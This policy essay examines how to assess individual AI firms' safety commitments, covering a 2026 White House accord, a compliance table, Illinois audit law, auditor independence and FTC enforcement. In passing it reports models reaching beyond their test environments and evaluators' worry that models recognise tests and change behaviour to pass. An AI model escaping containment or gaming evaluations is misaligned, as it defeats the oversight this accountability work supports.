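The effect didn't last for every company. Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024 and only seven in 2025. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but not for its 2025 model. The average score fell from 58 to 41, which Wan and colleagues describe as a decline in transparency. The size of the fall is hard to interpret, since they replaced more than half of the indicators, made others stricter and assessed a different group of companies. AI21 Labs' omissions are firmer evidence of a decline, because the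 company had disclosed the same kinds of information the year before.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. As evidence, he said that more than half of them had answered it. But five of nine companies answered in summer 2026, compared with five of eight for the winter edition (Fortune, 2025), so participation has not grown lately. A company also gives up much less by answering a survey than by delaying a model.

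Grading has had no visible success in holding firms to their pledges to pause, the commitment that would burden them most. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all revised their frameworks in the first half of 2026, after the Institute had published three rounds of grades, and its reviewers found that all three firms had retreated from those pledges. They might have retreated further without the grades. Testing this would require a comparable group of frontier developers that nobody was grading, but the Institute selects its companies because they are at the frontier.

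## What must a report contain for one firm's commitments to be assessed?

Most reviewers who grade firms by name start from their own idea of good practice. To find out whether a firm kept its word, a reviewer has to start from the promise, and record six things for each firm and each commitment:

1. the duty, as it applies to that firm;
2. the test, meaning what would count as keeping the promise;
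3. the evidence, and who holds it;
4. who checked the evidence;
5. the date of the check;
6. a status, which can be met, partly met, not met, not applicable or not shown.

"Not shown" means that the reviewer found too little evidence to decide. Reviewers often merge it with another status. If Wang and colleagues had used all five statuses, they could have recorded Amazon's outside testing as "not shown" instead of giving it a zero, and Palantir's protection of model weights as "not applicable" instead of giving it full marks.

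The date of each entry matters because firms change their promises as well as their conduct. METR's December 2025 entry on Anthropic's condition for halting development would be inaccurate without its date, because Anthropic has since weakened that condition.

### What six firms promised in September 2026

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a good place to try this out, because it is short and now has deadlines. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. Each company should have:

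- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing from outside;
- an independent committee of its board of directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the problems get fixed.

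Suppose an OpenAI model gets onto the internet without permission during a test. A control should detect this. If the control fails, the internal team should notice the failure, and the auditor should notice if the team doesn't. The board committee should then make sure somebody repairs the control. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed similar incidents, in which models reached beyond their test environments.

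The accord had no firm deadlines. After members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December, the White House announced some dates. CNA (2026), a Singapore-based news outlet, reported most of them. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) has the fullest quotation on technical controls. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its quotation matches the shorter one CNA printed, so it is probably accurate.

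| Layer | Milestone | What a firm could leave undone and still meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | Switching on any new control |
| Internal team | Form the team by 31 December 2026 | Finding or fixing any problem |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 | Showing the auditor anything important |
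| Board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the accord | Acting on what the committee hears |

The last column shows the box-ticking objection in its simplest form. Two weeks before the accord, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside evaluation could end up as "a checkbox exercise". To prevent this, she wanted measurement standards, compulsory repairs, a clear division of responsibilities and a way to tell the relevant outsiders about failed safety checks. The minimum standards due in January may supply some of the measurement standards, but none of the milestones requires a firm to tell outsiders about a failed check.

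A reviewer can answer much of this objection by recording separately whether each layer exists and whether it works. The milestones cover whether it exists, and the accord covers whether it works, because the signatories promised to have people assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". By February 2027 a reviewer could reasonably expect to know whether Meta has hired an auditor, but not yet whether Meta's controls work, since the auditor needs time to test them.

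### Whose duty is it?

The signatories presented the accord as a common effort. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that developers were "moving together as one". However, the commitments mostly apply to each company separately. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from a conservative American outlet, reproduces much of the text, including the statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Meta, for example, can't meet its commitment to hire an auditor by pointing to the auditors that the other five companies have hired.

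The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Because this is joint work, a record can show whether a firm took part, but no single firm can be held responsible for the outcome. A firm may even have an excuse for not attending. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination on the pace of AI development.

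It is less clear whether the firms must set the minimum standards jointly or individually. The White House announced that the signatories had committed to "having in place minimum internal standards for internal controls", which could mean one shared set or six separate ones. If each firm writes its own, a firm could meet the deadline with undemanding standards, and six firms marked "met" could have very different ones. If the standards are shared, one reluctant firm could make all six late, and readers would want to know which one. The word "internal" suggests that each firm writes its own, but a reviewer should settle this before scoring any firm.

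The board committee's deadline is less firm than the others. In the wording that CNA quotes, the companies "agreed" to form a team and hire an auditor, but only "will aim" to have the committee meet. *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026), in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, reports the meeting as something the companies "must" do. If Google's committee first meets on 10 February, Google will have missed the newspaper's deadline but may have kept the commitment as the White House reported it. It is probably fairest to publish the meeting date next to the status, so that readers can apply either standard.

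Reviewers also need to know which company they are assessing. xAI signed in September, but NPR calls the signatory SpaceXAI, and CNA lists SpaceX among the companies at the December meeting. Someone has to establish which company's board should set up the committee. The same question arises to a lesser extent with Google, because shareholders elect the board of its parent company, Alphabet.

The four layers are for companies that train and deploy frontier models, but Nvidia mainly designs chips. It might argue, perhaps correctly, that some of the duties don't apply to it or apply only to a few of its models. But Nvidia signed without any reservation in the published text, so a reviewer should not mark a duty "not applicable" until Nvidia has made that argument.

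### The blank table

Six firms and five milestones give thirty answers:

| Firm | Internal team (31 Dec 2026) | External auditor (31 Dec 2026) | Roadmap for controls (31 Dec 2026) | Minimum standards (31 Jan 2027) | Board committee meeting (31 Jan 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | | | | | |
| Google | | | | | |
| Meta | | | | | |
| Nvidia | | | | | |
| OpenAI | | | | | |
| xAI | | | | | |

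The accord doesn't require firms to disclose the information needed to assess them individually. The National Law Review, a legal publication, notes that it doesn't require anyone to publish the audit reports and doesn't assign a federal agency to supervise compliance. Of the five milestones, only the roadmap involves any public disclosure, and the six firms could satisfy it with one joint announcement. The News International reports that companies "must publish" their process for implementing controls, but the White House said they agreed to "announce" it. The reported milestones don't require a firm to name its auditor, release its standards or confirm that its board committee met.

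The task force could publish the answers itself. According to Crowell & Moring, it has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI. That period ends on 1 February 2027, the day after the last milestones, if counted from Trump's announcement of the task force on 4 October. But the assignment doesn't include a check on each signatory. Officials could easily write only a sentence or two about the group, which might not fill any of the thirty cells.

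Cost is a poor reason to leave the table blank. Each board committee is supposed to review its own company's compliance by the end of January, so someone at each firm will have to collect the same answers anyway, and publishing them would take about a page. The audits are a real expense that a smaller developer might struggle to pay for, but none of the six signatories is small.

### One answer in full

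Anthropic's choice of auditor shows why a report needs the other five entries as well as a one-word status. In mid-September, before the accord, Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside the company with access much like an employee's. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies. The two firms' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest.

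Suppose that Anthropic names Accenture as its auditor under the accord. On the public evidence, a strict reviewer might then write:

| Entry | Anthropic: external auditor |
|---|---|
| Duty | Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026; the auditor should be independent and assess whether the controls work |
| Test | A contract that covers all the controls, with an auditor that has no other business with Anthropic |
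| Evidence and holder | Press releases (public); contract (Anthropic and Accenture) |
| Checked by | The reviewer, from public sources only |
| Date | December 2026 |
| Status | Partly met: Anthropic has an outside evaluator, but one with other business at the company |

A more lenient reviewer might drop the condition about other business and write "met". Because both reviewers wrote down their tests, readers could see where they disagreed and decide for themselves.

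The record also helps a reviewer judge whether the accord caused a result. Anthropic made its arrangement with Accenture before it signed the accord, so even a clear finding of "met" would not show that the accord changed anything. The same caution applies to internal teams, since Crowell & Moring note that many developers already have safety teams. A reviewer should record when each team began work and whether the firm gave it new powers or only renamed it.

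### How other schemes collect the answers

The simplest way to fill in such a table is to ask each firm. The OECD does this for the G7's code of conduct by collecting the firms' own reports. If every firm answers the same questions under its own name, readers can get the first three entries fairly easily. The entry for who checked the evidence stays empty unless the firm had someone else check it. If an organisation summarises the reports to show what firms do in general, a reader interested in one firm should go back to that firm's submission.

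An outside body can check firms' commitments by giving all their models the same test. The UK's AISI gave the same sets of questions to five models in 2024, but withheld the models' names. If a tester did this for all six signatories and published the results by name, it could show, for example, whose models try to get round restrictions on internet access. This method suits commitments about how models behave, but it cannot show whether a firm's board committee met.

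Illinois has gone furthest, with a law that makes outside audits compulsory. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known by its bill number, SB 315, became law in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden, explain how the audits will work from 2028:

1. A large developer publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and has to comply with it.
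2. Each year it hires an independent third party to audit its compliance with the Act, including its internal controls.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". If it has not, the auditor explains each deviation and recommends improvements.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy with a summary. It also sends the report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

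Until now, reviewers couldn't see whether a firm followed its own safety framework, so they had to take it at face value. Illinois will require an auditor with inside access to check this separately for each developer. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Under the California and New York laws, by contrast, developers describe how they use outside assessors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a self-described policy commitment, not an audit mandate.

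Illinois also limits the audit duty to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Whether Nvidia needs an audit will therefore depend on its revenue and the computing used to train its models, rather than on whether it considers itself a frontier developer.

The phrase "substantially complied" is a weakness because, as Levi and colleagues summarise the Act, the auditor has to explain each deviation only if the developer falls short of substantial compliance. A firm that kept nineteen commitments and broke one might pass without its public report mentioning the broken one. An auditor could prevent this by reporting the status of every commitment whatever the overall verdict, and nothing in the summary suggests that the law would forbid it.

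The penalties are also modest. A developer that skips the audit or fails to publish the report faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that the law covers, those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary of the bill as it passed, states that the Act creates no private right of action, so a customer who reads an alarming audit can't sue the developer under it. A firm might prefer paying the first fine to publishing an embarrassing report, although a lawsuit by the attorney general would also attract attention.

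Illinois's audits will not fill in the blank table either. The auditors will check whether each firm complies with the Act and with its own framework, but they have no duty to look at the accord. Their first reports will also come more than a year after the accord's deadlines.

### A public verdict on private evidence

For AI developers, the six entries could be public while most of the evidence stays private. Financial audits already work this way. An auditor examines a company's invoices and bank statements, and shareholders rely on the auditor's opinion without seeing those records.

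Suppose Google's auditor examines an alarm that should sound when a model in training tries to reach an outside network. The auditor might read the logs, interview the engineers and try to set off the alarm. None of that has to appear in public. The published entry could be: "Partly met. We tested the alarm on five of six training systems in January. It failed on one. Google repaired it on 3 February, and we tested it again." An attacker would learn very little from this, because Google has closed the gap. A reader would learn that Google had an alarm, that it had failed on one system and that another system went untested.

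The security objection is stronger while a gap is still open. The auditor could then withhold the entry until the firm repairs the gap or 90 days pass, and publish only the number of entries withheld. Without the time limit, a firm could keep a failure secret by never repairing it. In a few cases, publishing even the status alone might still be dangerous after 90 days, and the auditor could extend the delay if it disclosed the extension.

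Redaction needs a similar limit. In Illinois the developer publishes the redacted copy, and according to LegiScan, the legislature exempted certain information related to the Act from freedom-of-information requests. A journalist may therefore be unable to read what was redacted. As a safeguard, the auditor could write the public summary and confirm that the redacted report still supports the verdict.

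Readers who can't see the evidence need to know what the auditor did not examine. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for *Fortune*, Desai (2026) warns that customers might mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. The time available also affects what an evaluator can examine. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which they answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. In an example reported by NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four, and reduced the scope of its assessment. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

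It would be true to write "tested by SecureBio", but far more useful to add that SecureBio did the testing in a fifth of the time such work often needs. SecureBio deserves credit for disclosing this. An evaluator that published nothing about its testing conditions might have had even less time, and its report would probably look more reassuring.

Auditors can also learn only a limited amount by testing a model. Evaluators told NPR they worry that models will recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it. A week of tests in which no model broke its restrictions is therefore weaker evidence than six months of logs from ordinary use showing the same, and the entry for evidence should state which the auditor had.

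### What makes an auditor independent

The accord calls for an independent auditor but has no rules on who qualifies. As Avani Desai points out in *Fortune*, two developers could fulfil the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. She recommends minimum qualifications for assessors, independent review of their work and, where appropriate, accreditation. Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as *Fortune* disclosed beside her article. These measures would tend to bring business to firms like hers and keep some competitors out.

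Her argument is still good. The National Law Review identifies the same gap, and the problem with an auditor reviewing controls it helped design is clear without accounting expertise. The proposed remedies need more scrutiny than the diagnosis, because each might make audits more expensive without making them better. Law firms have a similar but weaker interest. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one, but their memorandum is labelled as advertising under some states' rules.

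Illinois law bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, bars the developer from making payment depend on the results, and requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, adds that the auditor must get access to the material it reasonably needs. McDermott says the financial rule excludes any interest other than payment for the audit. If that covers income from other contracts, Accenture's other business with Anthropic might disqualify it from auditing Anthropic under the Act, though this would depend on how the attorney general reads the Act.

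Under these rules, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor remains under commercial pressure. Even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the findings, the developer can hire another auditor next year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" over outside evaluators. A fixed contract of several years would reduce this pressure, as would requiring the developer to publish its reasons for replacing an auditor.

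An evaluator that refuses payment can still have other ties to the companies it evaluates. METR takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, but it disclosed in one evaluation report that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff, and some people who worked on that evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

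A rule against all such ties would probably exclude most of the people who can do the work. The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will usually have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. It seems more sensible to forbid the financial ties, which an auditor can avoid, and to require disclosure of the personal ones. For each firm, the entry for who checked the evidence should then answer a few plain questions:

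- Who chose the auditor, and who paid?
- What other business do the two companies have with each other?
- Did the auditor help to design anything that it then assessed?
- How much time and access did it get, and how much had it asked for?
- Could it publish its findings without the firm's approval?

An auditor can answer all of these without revealing anything about the model.

### Could the Federal Trade Commission hold one firm to a joint promise?

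The accord contains no penalties, and Duball reports that the administration announced no way of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding". Commentators who want firmer enforcement usually mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that by making their commitments public, the companies may have enabled the FTC to act against any company that breaks them. The Institute cites no case in which the FTC has done anything similar.

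The FTC could not enforce the accord itself. It can act against deceptive business practices, but it would have to show that a particular firm had made a claim likely to mislead its customers about something that mattered to them. The joint form of the promise need not prevent such a case. Six executives signed a text that commits each of their companies, so the FTC could bring a case against Meta without proving anything about Google.

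A bigger obstacle is how vague most of the promises are. Some would be much easier to test than others:

| What the firm promised or claimed | How hard it would be to show deception |
|---|---|
| It will have "robust" internal controls | Very hard, because the accord doesn't define "robust" |
| Its board committee "will aim" to meet by 31 January | Hard, because the FTC would have to show that the firm never meant to try |
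| It will hire an external auditor by 31 December | Easier, although a missed deadline doesn't prove that the firm was lying when it agreed |
| "An independent auditor has confirmed that our controls work" (a possible later claim) | Easiest, if no such audit took place or the auditor found the opposite |

Another weakness of the milestones as evidence is that the public learned of them from a White House statement. A firm could therefore argue that it never made those promises to its customers in its own words. The accord is better evidence because the executives signed it, and some also promoted it. According to The Western Journal, Mark Zuckerberg posted after the signing that the commitments should give people more confidence that each lab's technology would work as intended. If Meta failed to carry out the commitments, the FTC could cite his post as evidence that the company wanted the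 public to rely on them.

Firm-by-firm records would make it easier to bring a legal case against a firm. A firm that publishes "external auditor: met" makes a definite claim about the present, which an investigator can check by asking for the auditor's contract. This gives lawyers at the six firms a reason to advise against publishing anything so definite. If the table is voluntary, mostly firms that are confident of their answers may therefore fill it in, and readers could reasonably wonder about a signatory that left its row blank.

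An FTC case against one signatory seems legally possible but, for now, politically unlikely. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials who lead the task force, according to Crowell & Moring. That role may give him an unusually good view of which firms are behind. But suing would be awkward for him, because his own task force is carrying out the arrangement for a president who prefers the industry to police itself. Duball noticed that Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that would deal with bad actors, but Trump was giving reporters an offhand answer, which is weak evidence of policy.

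The Cato Institute worries that the government might use the accord too freely. It asks who would decide whether a firm's controls are "robust", and whether a favourable audit would protect a firm from legal action. Without agreed answers, officials could punish a company they disliked and overlook the same failing in another. Such favouritism would be much easier to spot if somebody wrote down the test for each commitment before the deadlines and applied it to all six firms.
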